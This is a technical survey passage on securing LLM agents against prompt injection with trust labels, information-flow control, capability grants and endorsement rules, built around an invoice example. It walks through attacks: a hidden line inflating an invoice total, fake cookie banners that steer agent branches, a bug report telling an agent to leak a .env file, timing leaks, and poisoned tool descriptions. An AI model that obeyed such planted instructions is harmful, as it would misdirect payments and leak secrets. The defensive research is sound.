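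The label for `status`, in the last line of the program, is less obvious. The developer wrote both "query" and "pay", so a runtime that tracked only direct copying and arithmetic would label `status` as {}. But whoever edits the page can choose between the two words by changing the total, and anyone who sees "query" learns that the secret order was for less than the invoice.

Researchers call this an *implicit flow*. To catch it, the runtime keeps an extra label for the current point in the program, called the program-counter label. Testing `excess` raises this label to {U, S} inside both branches, and every value assigned there gets it too. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) tracks such control dependencies along with direct ones. Garby and colleagues point out that the confidentiality guarantee of FIDES, another defense against prompt injection, does not cover control dependencies.

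### One label for the whole step

A runtime can avoid labeling every value by keeping one label for the whole computation. LIO, the Haskell library that ELBA uses for information-flow control, takes this approach. Stefan, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions*, describe a *current label* that rises as the computation reads data. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015) gives the two rules:

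- If the current label is c and the computation reads data with label d, the current label becomes c ⊔ d.
- The computation may write to a place with label e only if c ⊑ e.

Reading is therefore easy, but each read can limit where the computation may write afterwards. Stefan and colleagues also give each computation a *clearance*, an upper bound on its current label. For instance, a clearance of {U} keeps a step from reading secrets.

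A single label catches implicit flows without extra work. A computation has to read the invoice total before testing it, and from then on the current label covers whatever the computation does. But the label also covers things the page didn't influence. Once the invoice step has fetched the page, it can't write even a fixed message such as "step started" to a trusted log. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a program fetches data from `phony.com` and then tries to write to the user, and LIO stops it with an error.

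LIO's function `toLabeled` limits this effect. It runs part of the program as a separate computation with its own current label, then returns the result in an opaque wrapper that carries the label. The outer computation keeps its original label unless it opens the wrapper.

Zhou and colleagues use `toLabeled` for sub-agents. In their example, a sub-agent reads untrusted data and writes a direct message. The outer agent passes the wrapped message to a tool, `sendDM`, which checks the recipient and the message's label. Much like the privileged model in Willison's pattern, the outer agent never reads the message. Willison's quarantined model has no tools, but this sub-agent can use them because each tool checks the current label first. After reading a supplier's page, a sub-agent could still look up an exchange rate on a public site, but it couldn't write to a place that requires trusted data.

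Under their policy for the sub-agents, a model's privilege drops to that of whatever source it has just read. A step that has read the supplier's page may do only what the company would let the supplier do.

### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues designed a small language, the LLMbda calculus, to prove what labels guarantee when a program talks to a model. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which everything is a function, with three operators for conversations:

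- `@e` evaluates `e`, sends the value to the model as the next prompt, and returns the model's reply, which may be data or a program.
- `fork e` evaluates `e` in a copy of the conversation and then restores the original.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

A whole conversation c has one label, l. A prompt p with label m and its reply r extend the conversation to c + [(p, r)], and both the reply and the extended conversation get the label l ⊔ m. This is the rule for completion calls, with the earlier conversation as the context.

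Once a program has sent the supplier's page to the model, every later reply in that conversation is untrusted, even a reply about something else. The program can avoid this by sending the page inside a `fork`. The total still comes back with the untrusted label {U}, but the main conversation keeps its old label. If the main conversation contains secrets, the program can also use `clear` inside the fork, so that the model doesn't see them when it reads the page.

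Implicit flows can also go through a conversation. Garby and colleagues give the example of a program that tells the model to remember that x is false. If a secret value is true, the program then sends a second prompt telling the model to set x to true, which gives the conversation the label {S}. Finally, it asks the model for x. If the secret is false, the program skips the second prompt and the conversation stays public. The reply "false" would then be public too, although it reveals the secret.

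The calculus prevents this by ensuring that a program inside a branch can send a prompt only if the program-counter label is allowed to flow to the conversation's current label. The example program therefore stops with an error when the secret is true.

The main theorem establishes *noninterference*, which means that data can't affect any value to which its label may not flow. Let e₀ ∼ₖ e₁ mean that two programs are the same except in parts whose labels may not flow to k, and define ∼ₖ for values and conversations in a similar way. Let e ⇓ C, V mean that program e finishes with conversation C and value V. Then:

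If e₀ ∼ₖ e₁, e₀ ⇓ C₀, V₀ and e₁ ⇓ C₁, V₁, then C₀ ∼ₖ C₁ and V₀ ∼ₖ V₁.

In the invoice example, k is {S}, so the two programs can differ only in untrusted parts. One run reads a legitimate page and the other reads the page with the hidden line. The totals may differ because they are untrusted, but every value with a trusted label is the same in both runs. If k is {U} instead, the theorem protects secrets, so two runs with different purchase orders produce the same public values. Both guarantees hold however the model responds to the hidden line.

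The theorem assumes that the model is deterministic, meaning that the same conversation always gets the same reply. It also compares only runs that finish. In the example with x, the program fails if the secret is true and finishes if it is false, so anyone who can see whether it finished learns the secret. An attacker who can trigger many runs could learn something from each.

Programs can also test a value's label, which they must do to enforce a policy. But the result of a test can reveal information when there are more than two levels. The theorem therefore covers only programs that don't test labels, programs that use a single label besides {}, and programs that use one of two restricted kinds of test.

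Real models usually sample their replies from a range of likely ones, so Garby and colleagues replaced the assumption of determinism with probabilities in a later version of the calculus. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the first and second program's probabilities for each outcome that an observer at level k can distinguish. The theorem guarantees that there is some ω, adding up to at most 1 over all outcomes, with μ₀ ≤ ω and μ₁ ≤ ω for every outcome. If both programs always finish, μ₀ and μ₁ each add up to 1, so both must equal ω, and the observer sees the same probabilities. If the programs sometimes fail to finish, the absolute differences between μ₀ and μ₁, added over all outcomes, can't exceed the sum of the two failure probabilities.

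Garby and colleagues checked this proof in Lean, a programming language that can also verify proofs. They also wrote the interpreter in Lean and proved that it follows the rules of the calculus, so the guarantee applies to the program that runs. The proof doesn't cover the model, and it assumes that each reply is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. A provider that carried information over from one request to the next would violate this assumption. The guarantee also depends on the developer labeling the data sources correctly.

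### How labels get lost

Garby and colleagues found several flaws in CaMeL, which tracks labels in Python programs but has no such proof. If a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer text, CaMeL treated the whole text as trusted. For example, it would have treated the message "Pay 18,400 euros" as trusted even if the amount came from an untrusted source.

CaMeL also lost labels when it retried a task. If the model's program failed, CaMeL sent the error message back to the model, which wrote another program. An error message can contain text from a hostile page, but the retry loop ran outside the interpreter that tracked labels, so the new program started out as trusted. CaMeL censored error messages to reduce the risk, but without a formal guarantee.

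Strictly tracking retries means that one failed attempt that reads a web page makes all later attempts untrusted. Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in their calculus, avoids this by having the model write and correct its program using simulated data, which the runtime can treat as trusted. Only the finished program runs on real data.

Even with a correct interpreter, the runtime can't follow individual labels through a model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that a model's context is a single stream of tokens that may come from several sources, which makes it hard to decide which parts to label separately. A single label for the whole context is safe, but it can lead to *label explosion*, where every value ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

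Many systems therefore keep untrusted text out of the main model's context by storing it in variables, as Willison's pattern does. The text keeps its label when the model passes the variable to a tool. Some systems that Kolluri and colleagues describe also let the model read the variable's contents, but the model's context then takes on the text's label. Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, Prudentia, must list the tool calls it will make afterwards and explain why it needs to read the variable before it can do so.

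Labels can also disappear when an agent stores data for later. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that retrieves an invoice on Monday containing a false payment account added by an attacker. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. If the agent had saved only the text, the account number would come back without a label. Their system, SPA, saves the label with the value. The planning model sees only a description of the stored item, and the runtime retrieves the value and its label when it carries out the plan.

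Rewording text shouldn't remove its label either. The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) treats a summary or paraphrase of several stored records as a new record whose label is the join of their labels.

Sightline, a tool by Xu and colleagues, tries to remove labels that a completion didn't need. It applies a trained classifier to the model's attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones, to decide which inputs influenced the answer. In prompts from 2,103 groups of related code repositories, 12 to 14 percent of the inputs had no influence. Sightline removed 44 to 66 percent of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model, with its threshold set to miss about 1 percent of real influences.

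Xu and colleagues also tested the method on an agent under attack, where it removed half of the unnecessary labels. When they used the remaining labels to block actions based on untrusted data, none of the 34 attack calls got through. But the error rate holds only if new inputs resemble the calibration inputs, and an attacker can deliberately write unusual ones. Xu and colleagues also prove that an input can determine the answer even if the model gives it very little attention. Removing labels this way therefore gives up the certainty that merging them provides.

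### Marks inside the prompt

Some defenses mark untrusted text inside the prompt instead. For the invoice, the developer might put delimiters around the supplier's page and add a note that the text between them is untrusted and that the model should ignore any instructions in it. Spotlighting, which Garby and colleagues mention, is one such technique, and it makes the source of each input clearer to the model.

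Such marks may make the model less likely to follow the hidden line, but the page's author can imitate them, for example by adding a closing delimiter and then a new instruction. Unpredictable delimiters would make this harder, but the model could still follow an instruction that it recognizes as part of the page. Kolluri and colleagues classify defensive prompts as probabilistic defenses, which lack strong guarantees and remain vulnerable to sophisticated attacks.

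When the runtime keeps the label, the page's author can't change it by writing text, and the runtime marks the total as untrusted regardless of how the model treats the page. The label doesn't make the model more careful, so the model is as likely as before to answer "18,400".

A developer can use both methods. Prudentia gives its planning model information about labels and policies so that the model can avoid actions the runtime would block. The runtime still decides from its own labels, so a model that misunderstands this information may waste a tool call or ask the user an unnecessary question, but it can't override the policy.

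### Labels before the run

A runtime may detect a forbidden flow only after a step has sent messages or changed files. Static taint analysis looks for such flows before the program runs. It traces untrusted data from *sources*, where the data enters the program, to *sinks*, where it could do harm.

DeepClause's analyzer tracks untrusted values in agent programs written in DML, a language based on Prolog. These values include parameters, user input and everything a model generates. If a program inserts an untrusted value into a string, assigns the string to a variable and joins that variable to another string, the analyzer marks each result as untrusted. It applies its rules repeatedly until it finds no more untrusted values, so it can track them through any number of steps.

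The analyzer gives a critical warning if untrusted data reaches a tool that executes code, a high-severity warning if it reaches the system prompt, and a medium-severity warning if a model call inherits a conversation that contains untrusted text. These checks take about 200 lines of Prolog. But the analyzer examines each clause (roughly, each function) separately, so it can miss untrusted data that passes from one clause to another. It also doesn't recognize code that validates an input, so it may warn about data that the program has already checked.

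Girrens and Wang apply a similar analysis to plans written by a model. In SPA, the model writes the whole plan before any tool runs, in a language with only six kinds of step. Every dependency is visible in the plan's text, so SPA can calculate the labels and reject a plan with a forbidden flow before the plan has any effect. ELBA returns type errors to the model, but SPA ends the query without showing the model why the plan failed, so that the model can't keep revising an unsafe plan until it passes.

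Labels assigned before the run have to cover every value a source might return. If an agent's inbox contains messages from both colleagues and strangers, a static analysis has to treat every message the agent reads as untrusted. A runtime can label each message by its sender when it arrives, provided the mail system has verified the sender.

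## Deciding a call from its permission and its data together

A trust label has no effect until the runtime checks it. The runtime should do this at the sink, which here is the POST to the ledger. It already compares each request with the step's grant before performing it, so it can check the labels at the same time.

### The combined rule

A call f(a₁, …, aₙ) proceeds only if it meets three conditions:

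1. The step's grant covers f with these arguments.
2. ℓ ⊑ π_f, where ℓ is the label of whatever led the step to make the call, and π_f is the highest label that the sink's policy accepts for that decision.
3. ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument aᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the argument's label and πᵢ is the highest label that the policy accepts in that position.

The second of Kolluri and colleagues' two label conditions covers influence that doesn't appear in the call's arguments. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a step that copies a tool's name from a trusted list but calls the tool because of text an attacker wrote, which makes the decision to call it untrusted.

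For the invoice step, the company might let the ledger accept {S} for the decision, the account and the amount. All three may then depend on company secrets but not on untrusted data. The supplier's host might accept {U}, so a request to it may depend on untrusted data but not on secrets.

If the developer's code fixes the three operations in advance, the decision to POST and the account both have the label {}. The total has the label {U} because it came from the supplier's page. Since {U} is not a subset of {S}, the runtime blocks the POST. It does this whether the total is 1,840 or 18,400, so the company needs a safe way to let a correct total through.

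Relaxing the ledger's policy would not be safe. The company labels its own ledger trusted, so the next step that reads the entry would receive 18,400 with the label {}. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with secrets. One tool sends a private message to the user's own account and another lists sent messages as public data, so the secret loses its label.

Each argument in a call needs its own policy. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. A check that gives one verdict for the whole call must either block this harmless task or let the page change the recipient. The paper's monitor, PACT, gives each argument one of six roles, such as target, command or content,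 and the role determines how much trust the argument requires.

Assigning the roles can be difficult. If a developer classed the ledger amount as content, PACT would let 18,400 through. Fan and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover harmful content in an argument that may hold untrusted content.

A value can come from a trusted source without being one the user chose. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) considers a recipient address that comes from a trusted source when the user authorized only `manager@company.com`. A check of sources alone would accept that address, so the paper proposes also comparing each such argument with a record of what the user authorized. In the invoice example, this would catch a step that took another supplier's account from the company's own records.

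### Six attacks on the invoice step

Suppose the model chooses each operation after reading the page, so the hidden line can influence every later call. The step can also read the company's secret purchase order.

| Attack | Permissions alone | Labels alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step tries to open the configuration file | Stop it | Stop it only if the file tool's policy rejects untrusted decisions | Stop it |
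| The step contacts the attacker's host | Stop it | Stop it if the request contains secrets or the policy rejects untrusted decisions | Stop it |
| The step puts the order's amount in a request to the supplier | Don't stop it if the step may write the query | Stop it | Stop it |
| The step posts a false total to the ledger | Don't stop it | Stop it, along with correct totals | Stop it, along with correct totals |
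| The page makes the step use up its completion budget | Limit the loss | Don't stop it | Limit the loss |
| The timing of a permitted request reveals the order's size | Don't stop it | Don't stop it in general | Don't stop it in general |

Permissions are the simpler defense against the first two attacks because they don't depend on how the step came to make the request. If the model has read only trusted data and tries to open the wrong file by mistake, a check of the labels alone would allow the request, but the grant would still block it.

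For the third attack, the label check compares the order's label, {S}, with the highest label the supplier's host accepts, {U}. The runtime refuses the request even though the host is on the allowlist.

Stopping some versions of this attack requires both defenses. In the Claude Cowork case, the attacker's key determined who could read the files uploaded to an allowed host. A label policy based on the assumption that only the company could read uploads to that host would have approved the transfer. The policy's list of readers is correct only if the grant also restricts which account the call can use.

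In the fourth attack, the grant covers the POST, so the runtime can refuse it only because of the label on the total. If the model decided to make the POST after reading the page, that decision is also untrusted, and the call fails both the second and third conditions.

Labels don't count calls, so they can't protect the budget. FIDES, for example, treats completion calls as inconsequential and checks labels only before tool calls. A spending limit caps the loss, but an attacker can still use up the allowance and prevent the step from finishing.

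Santos-Grueiro proposes a separate permission for each occurrence of a call. Each permission records the operation, the remaining budget, the place in the sequence and an expiry time. The runtime uses up the permission before performing the operation, so text in a log can't increase the number of retries. The permission also contains a token for recognizing repeats, which would help when a ledger POST appeared to fail but had gone through.

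In the timing attack, the step reads the order, waits one second for every thousand euros in it, and then requests the supplier's page again. The request contains nothing secret, but the supplier can estimate the order's value from the delay. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) excludes timing from FIDES's guarantee, along with what an observer can learn from which calls the agent makes.

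A single label for the whole step would block this request because the step has already read a secret. But if a separate computation reads the order and returns a wrapped result, the outer step keeps its public label. It still has to wait for the result, so the timing of its later requests can leak information about the order. Developers can avoid this leak by having the step make its requests at fixed times.

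*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a related leak in which the number of requests a loop makes equals a secret number. It suggests capping the number of requests or combining the requests into one.

### CaMeL writes the plan first

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL in 2025 as a stricter version of Willison's two-model pattern. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, whose team includes some of CaMeL's designers, and Tallam and Miller describe how it works. Applied to the invoice, it has four stages:

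1. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen the supplier's page and will not see it later.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the page, stores it in a variable, and passes it to a quarantined model that extracts the total.
3. The interpreter attaches metadata to each value, recording its sources and permitted readers. The total's metadata therefore includes the supplier's page.
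4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a Python function that examines the arguments and their metadata. The ledger's policy can refuse an amount that came from the supplier.

This order of work gives CaMeL what Foerster and colleagues call *control flow integrity*, meaning that the planner alone determines which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. Control flow integrity doesn't protect the values in those calls, so CaMeL also needs the metadata and the policies.

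Untrusted data can also determine which of the planner's branches runs. Suppose the program updates the supplier's bank account if the page contains new payment details. An attacker needs only to add their own details to the page. The interpreter then follows the plan exactly and redirects future payments to the attacker, unless the policy for account updates blocks data from the page.

Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering* and demonstrate it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. Plans for such agents often include a branch that dismisses cookie banners. The researchers put a fake banner inside an advertisement. The quarantined model detected a banner, so the agent followed that branch, clicked on the advertisement, and went to the attacker's site. Policies are hard to write for these agents because the same click might close a banner or delete a file, depending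 on what is on the screen.

Narrower permissions can limit the damage from an attack. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) warns that an agent may enter an unexpected branch while it still has permissions meant for another part of the task. The runtime could, for example, grant permission to update accounts only in the branch that needs it, though this wouldn't help if the attacker steers the agent into that branch.

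### FIDES plans one call at a time

FIDES, designed by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose each call after seeing the result of the last one. To keep that model's context trusted, it hides some of what comes back:

1. The planner requests the supplier's page, and the runtime fetches it.
2. Adding the page to the conversation would make the whole context untrusted. FIDES therefore stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
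3. The planner asks a quarantined model to extract the total. The answer goes into a second variable.
4. The planner requests a POST with the second variable as the amount. The runtime substitutes the number and checks the labels before sending it.

FIDES hides only data that would raise the context's label. In an email, for instance, the planner may see a verified sender address while the body stays in a variable.

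When the planner's next step depends on what a variable contains, it can inspect the variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label. It can also request a narrower answer. Suppose a user asks an agent to create a calendar event if any recent email requests a meeting. The planner queries the quarantined model for such a request, accepts only yes or no, and reads the answer. If it is yes, the planner has the quarantined model put the date and participants in another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading.

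FIDES can enforce such a format through *constrained decoding*, which restricts the model to output that fits a schema. It then adds the answer's type to the answer's label. The types are ordered from yes-or-no values, through fixed lists of choices, to free text, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would refuse untrusted free text. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the planner they tested because few of the test tasks needed it, so their experiments don't show how well it works.

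Fan and colleagues claim that CaMeL and FIDES can't apply different rules to different arguments of the same call. This is wrong for FIDES, since Costa and colleagues describe a policy that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message. The claim better fits the general policies in Costa and colleagues' experiments, which don't check arguments.

Microsoft includes an experimental Python version of FIDES in its Agent Framework, a library for building agents. Setting `accepts_untrusted` to false on a tool blocks that tool once the context contains untrusted data, and `max_allowed_confidentiality` limits how confidential the context may be when the tool runs. Both settings apply to the whole context, so they are coarser than the combined rule.

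In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts bug reports on GitHub. One report contains a hidden instruction to read `.env`, a file that holds secrets, and post its contents as a public comment. Hiding is on by default, so the planning model never reads the report's text. If hiding is turned off, the model may follow the instruction and read the file, which makes the context private. The comment tool accepts only public contexts, so the runtime refuses the comment or asks the user to approve it.

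The defaults protect integrity better than confidentiality. If a developer forgets to label a tool's output, the framework treats it as untrusted but also as public. An unlabeled `.env` file would therefore pass the confidentiality check on the comment tool.

### Privilege that falls as a step reads

A label of U means only that the data is untrusted, but a company may trust different sources with different things. In ELBA, by Zhou and colleagues, the label lists the data's sources, so ELBA can lower a step's privilege to match what the step has read. This is a *low watermark* policy, an idea from the 1970s.

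Let A(s) be the set of operations that the company would let source s perform. After a step with grant G has read from sources s₁ to sₙ, it can use only

G ∩ A(s₁) ∩ … ∩ A(sₙ).

Suppose suppliers may submit invoices to a review queue but not write to the ledger. A step that has read the supplier's page can still put the invoice in the queue, even if its grant also covers the ledger. The attacker gains nothing from the hidden line, because anyone who controls the supplier's page could presumably submit a false invoice anyway.

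Under this policy, a step that reads the page directly loses access to the ledger for the rest of its run, so it is better to have a sub-agent read the page. Zhou and colleagues also restrict requests to keep data confidential. Their policies allow an agent to visit a fixed web address, but not after it has read sensitive data, because the request might reveal something about that data.

### Fixing the plan or letting it react

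CaMeL sets the plan before it reads any data, while FIDES and ELBA let the agent alternate between reading and acting under label checks. Researchers disagree about which is better.

*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) argues for fixed plans and divides web tasks into three groups. The first needs only ordinary code. The second also needs a model to interpret data, so an attacker can influence the result but not the sequence of actions. In the third, the data determines the actions, as when a user asks an agent to complete every task in their email. Fixed plans can't handle the third group, but the paper claims they can handle the vast majority of web interactions.

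That claim assumes each website offers a complete, trusted interface for programs. Without one, the planner has to anticipate every banner and error page, the difficulty Foerster and colleagues faced.

Zhou and colleagues object that fixed plans make agents less useful. Suppose the supplier's page gives another address on the same site for a corrected invoice. A reactive step could fetch the corrected invoice, and the label checks would still protect the ledger. An agent following a fixed plan would stop or record the old invoice, unless the planner had foreseen this case.

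However, a reactive step gives the attacker more choice than a fixed plan does. After reading the page, the step may still make any call whose policy accepts untrusted decisions, so the hidden line could make it fetch useless pages until it runs out of requests. With a fixed plan, the attacker can choose only among the branches the planner wrote, and a reviewer can examine all of them before the run.

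Even a fixed plan may depend on text from third parties. Girrens and Wang note that a planner normally reads the names and descriptions of the installed tools, which someone else may have written. SPA can instead have the planner write its plan in terms of abstract tools and match these to installed ones afterwards.

*Kaer* (2026) describes a compromise for systems with several agents. The system starts with a minimal plan and changes it only if a subtask fails. The agent that observed the failure may be hostile, so it can report the cause only by choosing from a fixed list. The system then repairs the unfinished part of the plan with a fixed set of operations, so an agent that lies about the cause still can't write a new instruction into the plan.

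Fixed plans seem better whenever the user's request determines the steps, as it does for the invoice, because they remove choices the task doesn't need. Neither approach makes the invoice total trustworthy, however. Fixed plans also can't help a user who asks the agent to find an email from their boss and follow whatever instructions are in it, an example from *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026). That task needs a reactive agent and a reliable way to tell whether the boss wrote the email.

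### Letting an untrusted value through

*Endorsement* is a deliberate, policy-controlled step that lets an untrusted value count as trusted. Without it, the company could never post a supplier's total to its ledger. A runtime can endorse a value because of its form, because it passes a rule, or because a person approves it.

Kaer's fixed list of failures and FIDES's yes-or-no answers are endorsements by schema. They work only when every permitted value is harmless, which isn't true of an invoice total or a decision to pay. Santos-Grueiro points out that a request can fit its schema even if an attacker supplied the field that marks it as approved.

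When FIDES combines the labels of two yes-or-no values, the result still has the yes-or-no type. The combined label for twenty such values has the same type, even though together they can carry 20 bits, enough to pick one of about a million options.

**By rule.** Trusted code could endorse the total only if it equals the amount on the company's purchase order.

The comparison fails if the attacker can choose the order. Suppose the step takes the order number from the supplier's page, and the company has another open order for 18,400 euros. The hidden line can give that order's number along with the false total, and the two amounts match. The order number has to come from the company's own records, or the rule must also check that the goods and the supplier are right.

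A rule can also reveal the secret it uses. If it accepts any total up to the order's amount, a supplier who sees which invoices pass can find that amount by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. For whole-euro amounts up to 10,000 euros, this takes at most 14 attempts. Requiring an exact match reveals much less per attempt, and limiting the number of attempts helps in either case.

The runtime should limit what an endorsement covers. In Santos-Grueiro's system, trusted code can release a file path from an error log for use in one field, but the path can't then be used to select a tool or form part of a command. PACT similarly limits an endorsed value to certain roles and keeps the record of its original sources. For the invoice, the rule should endorse 1,840 only as the amount for that order and should not endorse the page it came from.

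A person can approve a call or endorse the data behind it, and Prudentia can prompt the user for either. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks that each require a trusted decision. The user has to approve ten calls if the agent reads the email without endorsement, but only has to make one decision if they endorse the email first.

Endorsing a whole document is risky because people and models may see different things in it. A person can't see the white text on the supplier's page, so they would see an ordinary invoice for 1,840 euros and endorse it. The model would then read the hidden line as trusted text. Showing the person the exact amount, account and order number in the proposed POST would be safer. The runtime must also send exactly the call the person approved, or the amount could change after approval.

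Prudentia doesn't let users remove a secrecy label from data in the same way. Kolluri and colleagues argue that whether to disclose something depends on the situation, so a user should approve each disclosure separately.

### Asking only when the check fails

Human approval works only if people read what they approve. Zhong and colleagues write that OpenAI's GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT, required confirmation before every tool call. Like Willison, they expect users to approve constant requests without thinking, and they add that some may give up on the system. Their system, RTBAS, requires confirmation only if a call fails its label check.

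Labeling the whole conversation would defeat this purpose, because one untrusted web page would cause a request for approval before every later sensitive call. RTBAS therefore estimates which parts of the conversation matter for the next action:

1. A screener picks out the relevant parts. It can be a second language model or a small neural network that uses attention scores.
2. The runtime joins the labels of those parts.
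3. It hides every part of the conversation whose label may not flow to the joined label.
4. The model chooses its next calls from what remains.
5. The runtime performs a call if the joined label satisfies the tool's policy, and otherwise asks the user.

Suppose the agent has read the supplier's page and the user then asks it to pay the office rent using the company's own records. If the screener marks the page as irrelevant, the runtime hides it and the payment needs no confirmation. If the user instead asks the agent to pay the supplier's invoice, the page is relevant, so the runtime asks for confirmation before the payment is made.

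Even when the screener makes a mistake, untrusted data can't avoid the check. If the screener wrongly leaves out the page, the model can't read it and may fail at the task. If it wrongly includes the page, the user gets an unnecessary request. Sightline's estimates don't have this safeguard, because its model has already read everything.

Some calls still need the user's approval even when nothing is wrong. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to look up a recipe for lamingtons, an Australian cake, and buy any special ingredients. The shopping list has to come from an untrusted web page, so RTBAS requires the user's approval before the agent buys anything. The user can recognize desiccated coconut as a reasonable purchase, but a clerk approving an invoice total would need to see the purchase order to check it.

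## Choosing how much to grant

Even if a runtime checks a call against its grant correctly, it can still allow something it shouldn't if the grant is too broad. How broad the grant should be depends on the task.

Suppose the company uses one accounting agent all day. To record an invoice, the agent must fetch a page, make a completion call and write to the ledger. To pay the rent, it needs a bank transfer, and to prepare the annual report, it needs last year's files. If task i needs the set of capabilities Nᵢ, a grant for the whole session must contain N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ … ∪ Nₙ. The agent can therefore transfer money while it reads the supplier's page. A separate grant for each task would prevent this, but somebody would have to write all of them.

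For some tasks, no fixed grant is right. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to copy a settings file into a project and later to publish the project on GitHub. Publishing is harmless if the file only turns on debugging output, but leaks a secret if the file contains an API key. A grant written in advance either allows both cases or blocks both.

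### What a tool can touch

Many MCP servers run on the user's machine with all of the user's rights. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, limit them with a method based on Android's app permissions:

1. The server's developer writes a manifest that lists general permissions, such as reading files or making outgoing connections.
2. When an agent starts the server, the user approves a specific version of each permission, such as one directory or one web address.
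3. The server runs in a container that exposes only the approved directories and environment variables, and a firewall blocks all other addresses.

The general permissions reveal little about a server. Of the manifests that a model generated for 296 popular servers, 83 percent included permission to make outgoing connections and 74 percent included permission to read files. Most of the restriction comes from the specific directory or address, which the user has to choose.

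In one test, a server that looked up places on Google Maps secretly switched to an attacker's address, and AgentBound's firewall blocked the connection. Another server told the time, but its description also contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers. AgentBound couldn't stop that attack because the transfer would go through a different tool that was allowed to make transfers. The container also installs the server's package before the firewall rules take effect, so a malicious installation script could use the network before then.

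A manifest may also be wrong about what the tool does. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool that is described as writing text to a file but also sends usage statistics, including the length of the text, to an outside server. Their prototype finds such effects by analyzing the tool's code. It starts from the function that the agent calls and looks for every operation that could write a file or open a connection.

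The analysis can't determine which file the tool will write, because the model supplies the path during the run. Developers therefore wrap each such operation in a small sandbox that receives separate limits for every call. A second analysis confirms that every operation has a sandbox and that the tool's code can't change the limits.

Adam and colleagues tested this on three recorded sessions, each in a harmless and a harmful version. The prototype made the right decision in all six cases. Code analysis alone got five right, and a sandbox with one fixed policy for the whole server got three. But the researchers assumed that each call already had a correct policy, so their test shows how to enforce a well-chosen grant but not how to choose one.

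The prototype also works only on tools written in Rust. The analysis is much harder in Python and JavaScript, which account for 93 percent of MCP servers according to a figure that Bühler and colleagues cite. If the server runs on someone else's machine, the agent's runtime needs proof that the machine is running the analyzed code.

### A permission for each call

A server's manifest has to cover everything the server might do for anyone. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) instead issues a permission when the agent proposes a call. A developer first writes a policy for each tool. The paper's example policy for bank transfers allows the purposes `pay_bill` and `send_payment`, requires the agent to hold a permission to check the balance, and limits each permission to one use within 30 seconds.

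When the agent requests a transfer, a policy engine checks this policy, the agent's record and the source of the recipient's account. If every check passes, the engine issues a signed token for one action on one resource in one session. A separate gateway verifies the token before it forwards the call, so a token for the ledger can't be used at the bank. If the agent gives a token to a sub-agent, the action and resource stay the same, and the lifetime and number of uses can't increase.

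The declared purpose is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model supplies it, and a model following an injected instruction can also declare `pay_bill`. The check on the recipient matters more, because AgentCap rejects a protected argument if its value appears only in untrusted content. If the company also protected the invoice total and treated its purchase orders as trusted, a total of 1,840 would pass because it also appears in the order, while 18,400 would usually fail.

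AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8. A denied request multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes 1 percent of the remaining gap to 1. The example policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for transfers. One denial lowers the starting score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes before it can make a transfer again. An attacker could hold up the company's work by causing a denial, as they could when ETAS stops a program after one.

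AgentCap was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in areas such as banking and travel, and 949 cases in which an attacker has planted instructions. AgentCap reduced the share of successful attacks from 45.6 to 5.1 percent with GPT-4o, and from 33.2 percent to zero with GPT-5.4. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from a single run.

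Some of the remaining attacks worked because the policy left an argument unprotected or didn't mark a field as untrusted. The researchers wrote the policies by hand after reading the benchmark's tool and task descriptions. A company can't read its employees' future requests, so its policies would probably fit them less well.

### Which source may fill which field

A model could narrow the grant for each request, but it might copy a hostile value into it. IntentCap, the system that Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, describe, divides the fields of a permission among four sources:

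| Source | What it may supply |
|---|---|
| The user's request | The goal, the selected files, the permitted destinations and any approvals |
| Workflow instructions | The procedure to follow |
| Tool schemas | The operation, the arguments it accepts and the scope of its credentials |
| The environment, such as files and tool results | Observed values |

In their example, a user selects two PDFs and asks an agent to extract the tables, save them as spreadsheets and open one issue in the GitHub repository `org/proj`. Hidden text in a PDF instructs the agent to open the issue in `attacker/repo`. IntentCap handles the request as follows:

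1. The runtime labels each input by how it arrived. If the source is unclear, as with a document pasted into the user's message, the input can't supply a destination or an approval.
2. A trusted component reads the most that the user has authorized from structured parts of the request, such as the selected files and named destinations.
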